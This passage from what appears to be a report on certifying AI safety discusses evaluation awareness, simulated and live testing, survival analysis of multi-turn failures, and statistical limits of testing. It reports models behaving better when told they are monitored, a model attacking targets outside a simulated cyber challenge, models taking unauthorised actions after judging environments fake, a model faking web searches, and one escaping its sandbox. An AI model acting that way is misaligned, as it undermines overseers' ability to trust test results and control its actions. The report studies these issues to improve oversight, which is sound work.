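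Researchers can also change a model's beliefs through what they tell it. *AI models can answer differently when told they are being watched* (Fadelli) describes an experiment in which ten models faced everyday dilemmas with a rule to follow. The models followed the rule more often when told that someone might monitor their answers than when told that nobody would. Averaged over 32 values such as sympathy and autonomy, the gap ranged from about 5 to 50 points across models. Monitoring isn't the same as testing, but the wide range is a reason not to apply a correction measured on one model to another.

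AISI tested Astra on difficult simulated cybersecurity challenges in which internet access seemed to be on by accident. When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When they explicitly ruled out internet access, it did so in 2 of 500. In its reasoning, Astra often considered whether the environment was simulated, and sometimes correctly identified flaws in the simulation. AISI doesn't know how much this influenced Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only when it correctly concludes that the targets are fake, the results are much weaker evidence of danger in real use.

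But a system can also wrongly conclude that its environment is simulated. AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers stated that parts of the environment were simulated and then took unauthorised actions. This kind of harm arises in the share of real use that a system mistakes for a test, which is f in the formula.

Developers could clarify much of this by publishing how awareness of being tested changes a model's behavior, as well as how often it occurs. Anthropic's analysis of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity linked awareness to a specific choice in 43 percent of audit transcripts, up from 32 percent for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) argues that Anthropic says little about whether those choices became safer or more dangerous, or by how much. Without that information, a buyer can't tell in which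 direction to adjust the test results.

### Tests built from real conversations

Building tests from real use can make them harder to recognise. Williams and colleagues took conversations with an earlier OpenAI model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after one of the user's messages. A newer model then wrote the next reply. As the table shows, GPT-5.2 judged these simulations to be tests no more often than it did real conversations.

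The method can also produce a forecast that outsiders could check after release. In 13 cases where a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common, the simulations predicted the direction correctly 12 times. OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts was right seven times. But the forecasts of actual rates for GPT-5.4 were, on average, no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue. The worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2.

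As in *DelusionEval*, the new model writes only one reply, so in a test at turn 50, the old model wrote the previous 49. Like any sample, the simulation is also likely to miss very rare harms. Outside auditors lack access to the private logs. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of older chats instead, the typical forecast was off by a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data.

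Agents are harder to simulate because their tools respond to files and services that have since changed. Williams and colleagues had another language model imitate the tools, then asked a judge to pick the real run from a pair. When the simulating model had access to the original run, a copy of the code and other aids, the judge chose wrong 49.5 percent of the time, close to the 50 percent expected from guessing. Without those aids, the judge chose wrong 11.6 percent of the time.

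OpenAI later simulated Astra on 54,218 internal Codex tasks, and the judge mistook the simulation for real traffic 42.6 percent of the time. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6 percent of these runs, compared with 2.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76 percent in the original traffic, which came from several models. OpenAI has acknowledged that a simulation that seems realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

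Astra received 53 percent fewer flags than Sol for serious misbehaviour, meaning actions to which a reasonable user would strongly object. The result was similar, at about 57 percent fewer, after OpenAI excluded tasks on which either model had mentioned a test. This check can't rule out an effect from Astra's awareness of being tested if that awareness didn't appear in its reasoning.

### Observing live use

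Developers can observe a system doing real work, so they don't have to imitate that work in a test. They can do this before public release by giving staff limited access, as OpenAI did with Astra. They can then compare the system's failure rate in a test with its rate in similar real situations, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

The drawback, as Williams and colleagues point out, is that letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harms that testers want to predict. Staff also use a model differently from the public, and OpenAI warns that results from internal Codex traffic don't directly measure safety for outside customers. A certifier could wait for monitoring after release, but by then buyers have already had to decide.

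### Looking inside the model

An issuer could, in principle, use a probe to identify which tests the system recognised as tests, even if the system never mentioned it, and then count only the others. If a chatbot passed 520 test conversations but recognised 90 percent of them, only 52 would count, and the 95 percent upper limit on its failure rate would rise from 0.57 to 5.6 percent. This rule is cautious because it assumes that clean results from recognised tests provide no evidence.

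Current probes are probably too inaccurate for such sorting. The probe that Feng and colleagues used had an AUROC of 0.814, so it would score a random test text as less test-like than a random real one about 19 percent of the time. Outside auditors also can't use probes on most commercial models, because developers don't give them access to the models' internal activity.

The other option is to suppress the model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test, but results from QwQ-32B show that suppression can directly weaken refusal. Feng and colleagues preserved part of the refusal mechanism while still suppressing mentions of tests, which restored about half of the lost refusals. An issuer who used this technique would need to show that the remaining change came from the model's beliefs about the test, because a higher failure rate might only reflect damage done by the intervention.

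## How long each conversation or run must be watched

Many testers seem to pick an observation length for convenience, such as one reply, four turns or ten tool calls. Medical researchers, who similarly have to decide how long to follow patients after an operation, use survival analysis, the statistics of the time until an event happens. For a safety test, the event is the first harmful reply or action.

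### Survival, hazard and censoring

Let T be the turn at which a conversation first fails. The survival function is the chance that the conversation gets past turn t without a failure:

S(t) = P(T > t)

The hazard is the chance of a first failure at turn t, given no failure before it:

h(t) = P(T = t | T ≥ t)

A conversation survives t turns only by surviving each of them, so

S(t) = [1 − h(1)] × [1 − h(2)] × … × [1 − h(t)]

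A conversation is censored if it ends, or the tester stops watching, before any failure. If it is censored at turn 10, the tester knows only that T, the turn of the first failure, is greater than 10. The same definitions work for agents, with steps or hours in place of turns.

The hazard at a given turn counts only conversations that were safe until then, so it can differ greatly from the share of all replies that are unsafe at that turn. In *TAF-MED* (2026), which covered 4,000 three-turn conversations with users who said they meant to treat themselves, 26.4 percent of replies were unsafe at the first turn, 63.0 percent at the second and 53.1 percent at the third. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 1,565 failed at the second turn, a hazard of 53.7 percent. Of the 1,350 still safe after that, 224 failed at the third, a hazard of 16.6 percent. Most of the unsafe third replies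 came in conversations that had already failed.

For a certificate, the first failure usually matters more than a later recovery. In 495 conversations in *TAF-MED*, the reply was unsafe at the second turn and safe again at the third, but by then the user already had the dangerous advice.

### Why the shape of the hazard matters

If a chatbot that has not yet failed has a 0.1 percent chance of failing on each turn, however long the conversation has run, its chance of failing within t turns is 1 − 0.999^t. That is 0.5 percent for 5 turns and 18 percent for 200. A tester who ran enough five-turn conversations could measure the per-turn chance and calculate the 200-turn figure correctly.

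Now suppose a chatbot has no chance of failing in the first 20 turns and a 0.2 percent chance of failing on each turn after that. Five-turn tests will never find a failure, no matter how many are run. But a 200-turn conversation has 180 of the later turns, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.998^180, or about 30 percent.

Real systems have hazards of different shapes. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) adapted a psychological test in which children can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent could take a small reward and end the run, or keep waiting for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs of eight models, GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku had a low, nearly flat hazard. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite tended to take the small reward early. Llama 3.1 8B and Devstral Small had an early peak and then a second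 rise late in the run, which a five-step test would have missed.

Taking the reward was not a safety failure, because it hurt nobody and the rules allowed it. The hazard also depended heavily on the instructions. At each step, the odds of taking the reward were 8.65 times as high for an agent told to play a child as for one told to play an adult. A hazard curve therefore describes a model in a particular setting, and an issuer can't assume it applies to another product built on the same model.

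### Conversations that end early

Most users leave long before turn 200, so logs of real use contain many censored conversations. The Kaplan–Meier estimator is the standard way to include them:

Ŝ(t) = product of (1 − d_i ÷ n_i) over all failure times up to t

Here n_i is the number of conversations still under observation just before failure time i, and d_i is the number that fail at that time. Each conversation stays in the calculation until its observation ends.

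Imagine 100 conversations in which 4 fail by turn 10, another 40 end there safely, and 7 of the remaining 56 fail by turn 50. The chance of surviving the first stage is 96 ÷ 100, or 0.96. The chance of surviving the second, for a conversation that reaches it, is 49 ÷ 56, or 0.875. Multiplying them gives

Ŝ(50) = 0.96 × 0.875 = 0.84

so the estimated failure rate by turn 50 is 16 percent. Dividing the 11 failures by 100 conversations gives 11 percent, which treats the 40 that ended early as though they had stayed safe to turn 50. The estimate of 16 percent is also rough, with a margin of error of about nine percentage points, because only 56 conversations went past turn 10.

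If the 100 conversations come from real use, 11 percent is the share that actually contained a failure. The 16 percent is an estimate of how many would have failed if everyone had kept talking until turn 50. A company needs the 11 percent figure if its users behave just like these, and the 16 percent figure if it expects longer conversations.

The estimate of 16 percent also assumes that the 40 conversations that ended early would have gone on to fail at the same rate as the 56 that continued, which adds five failures to the 11 observed. But many of those 40 users may have left because they had asked a simple question and got an answer, and their conversations might never have gone wrong. Others may have left because the replies were becoming strange, and a failure might have followed soon. Without the assumption, the failure rate by turn 50 could have been anywhere from 11 percent, if none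 of the 40 had failed, to 51 percent, if all of them had.

*The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how users' requests develop over several turns, describes conversation depth as "an observed outcome, not an assigned treatment". When length isn't assigned, the point where a conversation ends may be related to its risk. Testers can avoid this problem by setting the length themselves, for example by stopping every conversation at turn 50. They still have to watch for tests that end early for other reasons, such as an agent finishing an easy task or a simulated attacker starting to refuse to attack.

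In *SaFeR-Steer*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the Kaplan–Meier method to chatbots that accept images. They scored each reply from −3 to 3 for safety, counted the first score below 2 as the failure, and censored dialogues that were still safe after ten turns. The models trained on multi-turn attacks stayed safe for longer than the original models on all five sets of test dialogues. However, the dialogues opened safely and turned risky at arbitrary points, so the survival curves partly reflect when the scripts introduced the danger. To learn how the risk of a first failure changes as a dialogue gets longer, testers would need to deliberately vary when the dangerous request appears.

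### Time-to-Inconsistency

In *Time-to-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) used survival analysis to study how long nine language models would stick to a correct answer. They asked 700 questions across 39 academic subjects and kept only conversations in which the model's first answer was right. They then challenged the model up to eight times, with messages such as "Are you sure?", an insult, or a claim that most people disagreed. They counted the first wrong answer as a failure and treated conversations with no wrong answer after eight rounds as censored.

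The data include 36,951 turns. The paper doesn't give the number of conversations, but it must be more than 4,000, since each had at most nine turns. The researchers set aside a fifth of the data for testing, but the paper reports detailed outcomes for only 140 test conversations, far fewer than a fifth of the total. Of those 140, 88 failed, in round 5.7 on average, and 52 lasted all eight rounds.

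The researchers compared several ways of modelling the hazard. The best known is the Cox model,

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(βx)

in which a factor x, such as the difficulty of the question, multiplies the hazard by the same amount at every turn. An accelerated-failure-time model instead assumes that a factor stretches or shrinks the time to failure:

log T = μ + σε

where μ depends on the factors and ε is random variation.

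Li and colleagues preferred the accelerated-failure-time models to the Cox models for two reasons. The effect of abrupt changes in the user's messages varied from turn to turn (p = 0.032), which violates the Cox model's main assumption. The accelerated-failure-time models also predicted survival more accurately, with an average squared error of about 0.18 compared with 0.34. Both kinds ranked conversations by risk about equally well.

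The size of the advantage is doubtful, because most of it comes from the last few rounds. In round eight, one of the preferred models had an error of 0.000, which would mean it predicted every conversation's outcome perfectly. The way the calculation handled conversations that survived to the end may explain this. A third method, which makes no assumption about the shape of the hazard, had an error of 0.19. The results are therefore better evidence against the Cox model than for any particular alternative.

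The most striking finding concerns drift, meaning change in the content of the user's messages. The researchers represented each message as a list of numbers, e_t, that captures its meaning, and calculated

drift at turn t = 1 − cos(e_(t−1), e_t)

Abrupt shifts from one message to the next were associated with earlier failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard of failure was about 4.7 times as high. Greater cumulative drift, the sum of all the shifts so far, was associated with conversations lasting 1.4 to 2.6 times as long before failing. Li and colleagues conclude that models can adapt when a conversation changes gradually.

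There are reasons to doubt the protective effect. Cumulative drift can only increase, so longer conversations will accumulate more of it even if it has no protective effect. In the same paper, conversations in the top quarter for cumulative drift survived a median of only 4.2 rounds, compared with at least 7.8 for low-risk ones, which is the opposite of what a protective effect would produce. The challenges also came from eight fixed templates, so an "abrupt shift" may simply occur when a particularly persuasive template is used.

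Inconsistency also differs from harm. A chatbot that abandons a correct answer about astronomy has probably hurt nobody, and one that gave the same dangerous medical advice in every reply would be consistent. The way the hazard changes over a conversation may not generalize either. Li and colleagues describe a risk that accelerates over eight rounds, whereas in *TAF-MED* the hazard fell steeply after the second turn.

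### When a falling hazard is misleading

Short tests would be more useful if the hazard fell over time, because most failures would happen early. Some evidence suggests that agents' hazard does fall. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, Ord (2025) began with the simpler idea of a constant hazard, using METR's data on agents' success rates at tasks of different lengths. With a constant hazard, an agent that completes half of one-hour tasks would complete a quarter of two-hour tasks.

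Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, abandoned that idea in February 2026. Gus Hamilton had fitted the data with a Weibull curve,

S(t) = exp[−(t ÷ λ)^k]

where λ sets the time scale and k sets the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, falls if k is less than 1 and rises if k is more than 1. Every model had a k below 1, typically around 0.6, and Ord concluded that the hazard falls as a task goes on.

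*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) argues that the curve can't establish that, because it combines tasks of different difficulty. Suppose, for example, that half of all chatbot conversations have a constant hazard of 10 percent per turn and the other half 0.1 percent. The overall hazard at turn 1 is about 5 percent. By turn 50, nearly all the high-risk conversations have failed, and the hazard among those left is about 0.16 percent. The hazard has fallen by a factor of more than 30, although no conversation became safer.

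An issuer can use the overall hazard to predict failures among users with the same mix of conversations as the test. But if a customer's users mostly have the high-risk kind, a test that pools both kinds will badly understate their risk, and the low hazard at turn 50 won't apply to them.

Zhao's solution is to run each task more than once. If agents always succeeded at some tasks and always failed at others, two runs of the same task would both succeed exactly as often as one. If tasks of the same length were all equally hard, both runs would succeed with probability S². Under a Weibull hazard within each task, and provided that repeated runs are independent and difficulty doesn't vary with task length, the chance of two successes is

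m₂(t) = S(2^(1/k) × t)

If the hazard is constant, k is 1, and succeeding twice on a one-hour task is as likely as succeeding once on a two-hour task. If succeeding twice is more likely, k is above 1 and the hazard rises during a task.

Zhao applied this to two releases of METR's data and found no clear evidence of a falling hazard in any model. In the older release, the results for five leading models favoured a rising hazard. In the newer release, similar results for other leading models disappeared when the analysis included only tasks that people had actually timed. A k above 1 could also mean that difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs. Zhao recommends separating these explanations by repeatedly testing agents on the same task cut off at several lengths.

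These data record whether agents complete tasks, not whether they do harm, so they can't show an issuer how the hazard of harm changes over a conversation or run. They do show that an issuer should check whether a falling hazard comes from mixing different kinds of conversation before citing it as a reason to stop watching early.

### Rules for choosing a length

One rule is to make each test at least as long as a stated share of real use, such as 95 percent of users' conversations. The issuer needs logs to apply this rule, and the required length depends heavily on which logs it uses. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) compares the lengths of conversations in different collections, measured in tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. More than 90 percent of conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M have fewer than 1,000 tokens, compared with nearly 60 percent in WildChat. Many conversations in *ThoughtTrace*'s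 own collection have between 2,000 and 5,000.

Even with the right logs, simulated users may not match them. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes real customer-service chats with a median of three user turns and a 95th percentile of ten. The simulated chats had a median of six turns, but the software stopped them at eight, so none reached the 95th percentile of the real chats. A quarter of the simulated chats hit that limit.

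The percentile rule works only if the conversations it leaves out contribute little harm. But a small share of conversations can contain a large share of all turns. In figures from *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026), shared ChatGPT conversations had a median of 3 exchanges and a mean of 7.5, and Gemini conversations had a median of 3 and a mean of 11.2. If 95 conversations last three turns each and five last 100, the five contain 64 percent of the turns. For the chatbot with no hazard before turn 20, a test that stopped at ten turns, the 95th percentile, would miss every failure. The issuer should choose a percentile of turns instead of conversations, and set it higher for severe harms.

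Testers can also keep extending the test until the hazard stops changing, but this assumes that a hazard that has levelled off will stay level. The late rises in the marshmallow experiment are a counterexample, as is OpenAI's long-running model, which took an hour to find a way out of its sandbox. Testers should at least continue past any point where the system is known to change, such as when the context window fills up.

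Even if the hazard per turn is constant, short conversations without failures may not rule out a sizable risk in longer ones. Suppose 500 conversations of 20 turns each contain no failures. The rule of three then gives a 95 percent upper bound of 0.03 percent on the hazard per turn. At that rate, 5.8 percent of 200-turn conversations would fail.

Testers can also fit a curve to a short test and extend it. This assumes the curve keeps its shape beyond the data, and small samples give little information about that shape. Suppose 2 percent of 1,000 conversations fail by turn 20. A Weibull curve through that point predicts that 8 percent will fail by turn 200 if its shape parameter, k, is 0.6, 18 percent if k is 1, and 47 percent if k is 1.5. Only the timing of the 20 failures can distinguish these curves. About 13, 10 and 7 of them, respectively, would occur in the first ten turns, and chance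 alone could easily produce differences of that size.

More data doesn't always settle the matter. Ord reports that two curves fit METR's data about equally well but give estimates that differ by a factor of 20 for the length of task that agents complete 99 percent of the time. Someone certifying a low harm rate needs estimates at these extremes, where the choice of curve matters most.

Finally, testers can continue recorded conversations, as Williams and colleagues did, but start from late points. If the new system takes over at turn 150 and writes the next few replies, they can measure the hazard there without generating the earlier turns. By starting from many points, they can estimate the chance of getting through each stretch without a failure, then multiply those chances. If a 200-turn conversation consists of 40 five-turn stretches, each with a 99.9 percent chance of no failure, the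 chance of no failure in the whole conversation is 96 percent. To estimate the hazard of a first failure, testers should use only histories that don't already contain one.

This method assumes that the new system would have reached similar points by itself. As with the replayed logs in *DelusionEval*, an older system's bad replies can make the new one look more dangerous than it is. If the new system tends to lead conversations in directions the old one never did, the logs won't contain those conversations. With agents, testers also have to restore the files, accounts and tools to their state at that step.

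Of the four methods, late starts probably give the most information about long conversations for the money, if the issuer has logs. The issuer should also run some conversations from start to finish, to check that the hazards from recorded histories match those in histories the new system helped create.

### Many short tests or a few long ones

With a budget of 5,000 turns, a tester could run 1,000 conversations of five turns or 25 of 200. If the hazard h is the same at every turn and in every conversation, the chance of a clean result is (1 − h)^5,000 either way. Forethought's edition of Ord's half-life essay compares a constant hazard to radioactive decay, in which the expected remaining life is the same from any starting point. Turn 150 is then no more dangerous than turn 1, so testers can observe whichever costs less.

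With any other shape, the choice can determine the result. The table shows the chance of finding no failures with each design. The last column is for a design that splits almost the same budget between the two lengths.

| Hazard per turn | 1,000 conversations of 5 turns | 250 of 20 turns | 25 of 200 turns | 500 of 5 turns and 12 of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% at every turn | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.7% |
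| Zero to turn 20, then 0.2% | 100% | 100% | 0.01% | 1.3% |
| 2% at turn 1, then zero | Under 0.01% | 0.6% | 60% | Under 0.01% |

Short tests always miss the late hazard, and the 25 long tests usually miss the early one. The mix of short and long tests has at least a 98 percent chance of detecting each of the three hazards. A tester who doesn't know the shape of the hazard should therefore split the budget between the two rather than run only medium-length tests, which always miss the late hazard in this example.

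Detecting a problem is easier than certifying a low failure rate. If all 25 long conversations are clean, the 95 percent upper limit on the failure rate of 200-turn conversations is 11 percent. A thousand clean five-turn conversations give the same limit only if the risk of failure is the same at every turn. Without that assumption, lowering the limit to 1 percent would take 299 clean conversations of 200 turns, or almost 60,000 turns.

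Long tests also cover less variety. If 4 percent of topics reliably lead to harm, 25 conversations on randomly chosen topics have a 36 percent chance of missing all of them, while 1,000 would almost certainly include some. Testers can reduce this problem by using short tests to find risky topics, then running long tests on some of them.

A turn in a long conversation also takes more computation, because the model has to process all the earlier text before each reply. If every turn adds the same amount of text, the model processes about 33 times as much text in the 25 long conversations as in the 1,000 short ones. Storing some of the results of earlier computation can reduce the difference.

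Branching also saves money. The paths in each of Salmani and Lewis's conversation trees shared their early turns, so for ten trees the tested model wrote 27,300 replies instead of almost 123,000. A tester could run one conversation to turn 150 and branch from there to get many observations of late turns. But the branches would share their first 150 turns, so their results wouldn't be independent.

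## How much use must be observed before a pass

Watching a conversation to turn 200 shows whether it can go wrong late. A company with a million conversations a day also needs to know how often that happens, and a precise answer takes a large total exposure. If failures come at a constant average rate r per unit of use (a conversation, an hour or a mile), the rule of three gives the failure-free exposure t needed to rule out that rate with 95 percent confidence:

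t ≈ 3 ÷ r

To show that an agent causes harm less than once in 10,000 hours, testers have to watch it run for about 30,000 hours without a failure. A thousand copies running side by side would log that much use in 30 hours.

Those 30 hours would provide no evidence of how an agent behaves in its second week. Running more copies at once increases the total hours of use observed but not the calendar time covered, so an issuer has to decide how much of each it needs.

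### 275 million miles without a death

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculates how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. The United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. Showing with 95 percent confidence that self-driving cars do no worse would take 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet drove about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode between 2009 and 2015.

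The figure assumes that nobody dies during the test. If one person died, the test would need to cover about 435 million miles to support the same conclusion. Estimating the death rate to within 20 percent, rather than just showing that it is below a limit, would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years with the same hundred cars.

Testing for more common harms takes much less driving. Reported injuries occur 77 times per 100 million miles, so just under four million injury-free miles would be enough. Accepting a lower level of confidence also reduces the requirement. The car industry sometimes accepts 50 percent for individual components, and at that level the distance required without a death falls to 64 million miles.

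A popular chatbot accumulates exposure far faster than a fleet of cars. Three million conversations without harm would put the upper limit at one in a million, and a service with a million conversations a day has that many in three days. But a death on the road is hard to miss, whereas a harmful conversation may go unnoticed unless someone reads it. If reviewers catch only a share s of the failures, the upper limit on the true rate after n apparently clean conversations is about

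3 ÷ (s × n)

If the detection rate s is 10 percent, the service would need 30 million conversations to support the same claim. The issuer can't tell from a clean record that the detection rate is low, so it has to measure the rate separately, for example by planting known failures among the conversations reviewers see.

### What software engineers concluded in 1993

Safety engineers knew these calculations long before self-driving cars. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, Ladkin (2025) was disappointed that Kalra and Paddock's paper mentioned neither of two aerospace predecessors that were more than twenty years older.

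*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by Butler and Finelli of NASA, considers a flight-control system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A system that just met this limit would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before failing. With 10,000 copies on test at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear, and such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

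Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by repairing each fault as it appeared and extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on an experimental program whose chance of failure per input had fallen from 98 percent after the first repair to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

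The other paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), explains why reliability improves more slowly as testing continues. Faults that cause frequent failures tend to be found and fixed first. The remaining faults cause failures less often, so they take longer to find, and fixing them improves reliability less. In the paper's data from a command-and-control system, testing time grew almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold.

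A repair can also introduce a fault worse than the old one. Littlewood and Strigini therefore argue that confidence in a repaired system has to come from a long period without failures after the repair. The same applies when a chatbot developer patches failures that a red team found. A developer who adds clean results from before the patch to those from after it is assuming that the patch did no damage.

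Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but that engineers can test quickly. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected time to find a failure is the 1.14 million years given above for a system that receives ten inputs a second, 1.32 years for one that receives one input a day, and 16 days for one that receives one a month. They thought this exception was too rare to help with flight control.

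Chatbots fit the exception better. A person may take an hour over a conversation that a simulated user could finish in a few minutes, and a developer can run thousands of simulations at once. But every reply still has to be judged, and Butler and Finelli warn that checking whether an output is correct often takes longer than producing it. Littlewood and Strigini came to a similar view when they returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Cheap computing had made very long simulated tests possible, so the question was now whether to trust the test software and the method of deciding what counts as a failure, which in most chatbot tests today is another language model.

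### Even odds of another thousand hours

An upper limit on a failure rate doesn't directly give the chance that the system will get through its next month. For that, Littlewood and Strigini use Bayes' theorem, which turns a belief held before a test into a belief held after it. They begin with an observer who considers every possible failure rate λ equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's belief about λ has the density

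t₀ × e^(−λt₀)

For any particular λ, the chance of another t hours without a failure is e^(−λt). Averaging that over the observer's belief gives

P(another t hours without a failure) = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, the result is one half, so a thousand clean hours give only even odds of a second thousand. The chance of ten thousand more is 9 percent, and the chance reaches 95 percent for just 53 more. Being 95 percent sure of a clean year would require having seen 19 clean years.

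This result is consistent with the rule of three, though it may look harsher, because both follow from the same belief about the failure rate. After a thousand hours without a failure, the observer is 95 percent sure that the rate is below three per thousand hours. A system with exactly that rate would have only a 5 percent chance of getting through another thousand hours without a failure, while one with a rate near zero would almost certainly do so. Averaging over all possible rates, weighted by how likely the observer thinks each one is, gives even odds.

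The starting belief is rather unrealistic, as Littlewood and Strigini admit. Nobody who has just built an aircraft computer thinks that it is as likely to fail a hundred times an hour as once a century. They therefore also consider an observer with an informed opinion, described by two numbers, a and b. Roughly speaking, the observer starts out as if they had already seen a failures in b hours. The chance of another t clean hours then becomes

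[(b + t₀) ÷ (b + t₀ + t)]^a

Suppose the requirement is an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and the test lasts a thousand hours. One starting belief that meets the requirement after a pass has a = 0.11 and b = 837.2. An observer with that belief would have put the chance of a million hours without failure at 45.8 percent before the test, and passing only raised it to 50 percent. Nearly all the confidence came from the starting belief, though the test still had some value because a failure in the first hour would have changed the observer's mind a great deal.

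### What could justify a strong starting belief

One possible justification is the developer's record. If a company's method has produced n acceptable products out of n, and the observer began with no opinion about the method, the chance that the next product will be acceptable is

(n + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

Five successes in a row give a probability of 86 percent, and it takes 18 to reach 95 percent. The formula also assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity between products, or between the problems they solve. A chatbot developer is unlikely to have 18 acceptable earlier products, let alone 18 that resemble the new one.

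Engineers can overload a bridge or a pump in testing and infer that it will cope with ordinary use, provided it responds smoothly to load. Software often fails because of an unusual combination of events, so testers have no single stress to increase. A chatbot that refuses the most blatant request for a weapon may still answer a milder one phrased in the past tense, so passing a harsh test doesn't necessarily mean it would pass a gentler one.

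It may be more practical to require less reliability from the software. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance under which nobody may assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needs a lower probability of failure has to add separate protection. A payment service that rejects second refunds provides this protection for a refund agent.

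Other writers have read the 1993 paper as saying that nobody can demonstrate a failure rate below about one in 10,000 or 100,000 demands for any system. Littlewood and Strigini rejected that reading in 2011. They argued that what an issuer can credibly claim depends on the system, the evidence and the money available for testing, and that claiming the same limits apply to every system "would be absurd". They also favoured setting looser requirements for some systems at the start of their working lives, and openly acknowledging that accepting the remaining risk is a political choice.

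### Testing until the evidence is strong enough

The tests described so far fix the amount of testing in advance. In a sequential test, the results determine when testing stops. The classic version is the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s.

Suppose an issuer wants to pass chatbots that give harmful replies to 0.1 percent of prompts and fail those that do so for 1 percent, with about a 5 percent chance of error in each case. After every prompt, the tester updates a running total, the logarithm of how much better the 1 percent rate explains the results than the 0.1 percent rate does:

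- A harmless reply adds ln(0.99 ÷ 0.999), which is −0.00905.
- A harmful reply adds ln(0.01 ÷ 0.001), which is +2.303.
- The chatbot passes when the total falls to ln(0.05 ÷ 0.95), or −2.944.
- It fails when the total rises to +2.944.

If no replies are harmful, the total reaches the passing line after 326 prompts. Each harmful reply cancels out about 254 harmless ones (2.303 ÷ 0.00905). A chatbot with one harmful reply can therefore still pass after 580 harmless ones, but it fails immediately if it gives a second harmful reply within the first 185 prompts.

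A fixed-size test that kept both errors below 5 percent would need 628 prompts and allow up to two harmful replies. In Wald's test, a chatbot with a rate of 0.1 percent has a 72 percent chance of passing after only 326 prompts. This smaller number of prompts depends on the trials being independent, as do the other calculations here. The test's error limits also don't cover a chatbot whose rate lies between the two values, so an issuer shouldn't describe a pass as proof that the rate is 0.1 percent.

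Sequential testing is different from running an ordinary test and stopping when the results look good. Suppose an issuer plans to certify a harm rate below 1 percent after 299 clean prompts, but one reply is harmful. The issuer extends the test to 473 prompts, because a test planned at that size could allow one failure. If there is another failure, the issuer extends the test again. The table shows what happens when a chatbot's harm rate is exactly 1 percent.

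| Total prompts | Harmful replies allowed | Chance of passing if this were the only test | Chance of having passed by this stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 473 | 1 | 5.0% | 7.6% |
| 628 | 2 | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 773 | 3 | 5.0% | 10.7% |

Each row is a sound test if the issuer chose it beforehand. But if the issuer extends the test from one row to the next until the chatbot passes, the chance of false certification more than doubles. With no limit on extensions, the issuer would almost certainly certify this chatbot eventually. A reader who saw only the final report, "three failures in 773 prompts", could not tell that the issuer had extended the test.

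With anytime-valid methods, the tester can check the results after every prompt without this penalty. One simple version resembles a bet against the claim that the chatbot is unsafe. The tester starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.999 ÷ 0.99 (about 1.009) after each harmless reply, and multiplies it by 0.1 after each harmful one. If the true harm rate is 1 percent or more, this is at best a fair bet, so the score doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most one in twenty, however long the test goes on.

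The issuer can certify as soon as the score reaches 20, which takes 332 clean prompts. That is only 33 more than the fixed test needs, and unlike the fixed test, this one can continue after a failure. The guarantee covers only one unbroken record of one chatbot. It does not hold if the issuer discards a bad run and starts again at 1, which amounts to retaking the test, or changes the chatbot partway through, which mixes results from two products.

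### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Testers can also extrapolate to failures that haven't yet appeared. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic did this by converting each query's probability p of producing a particular harmful output into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

At high risk scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly linearly as that score rises. The researchers fitted a line to the ten highest scores in a test and extended it to predict the highest score in a much larger set of queries.

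Suppose, for example, that the riskiest of 100 queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the harmful output, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. The natural log of that probability, ln p, has shrunk in magnitude by a third, from −13.8 to −9.2. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, the riskiest of 100,000 queries will have about a 1.7 percent chance. A tester who sampled one reply to each of the 1,000 queries would probably have seen no harmful output.

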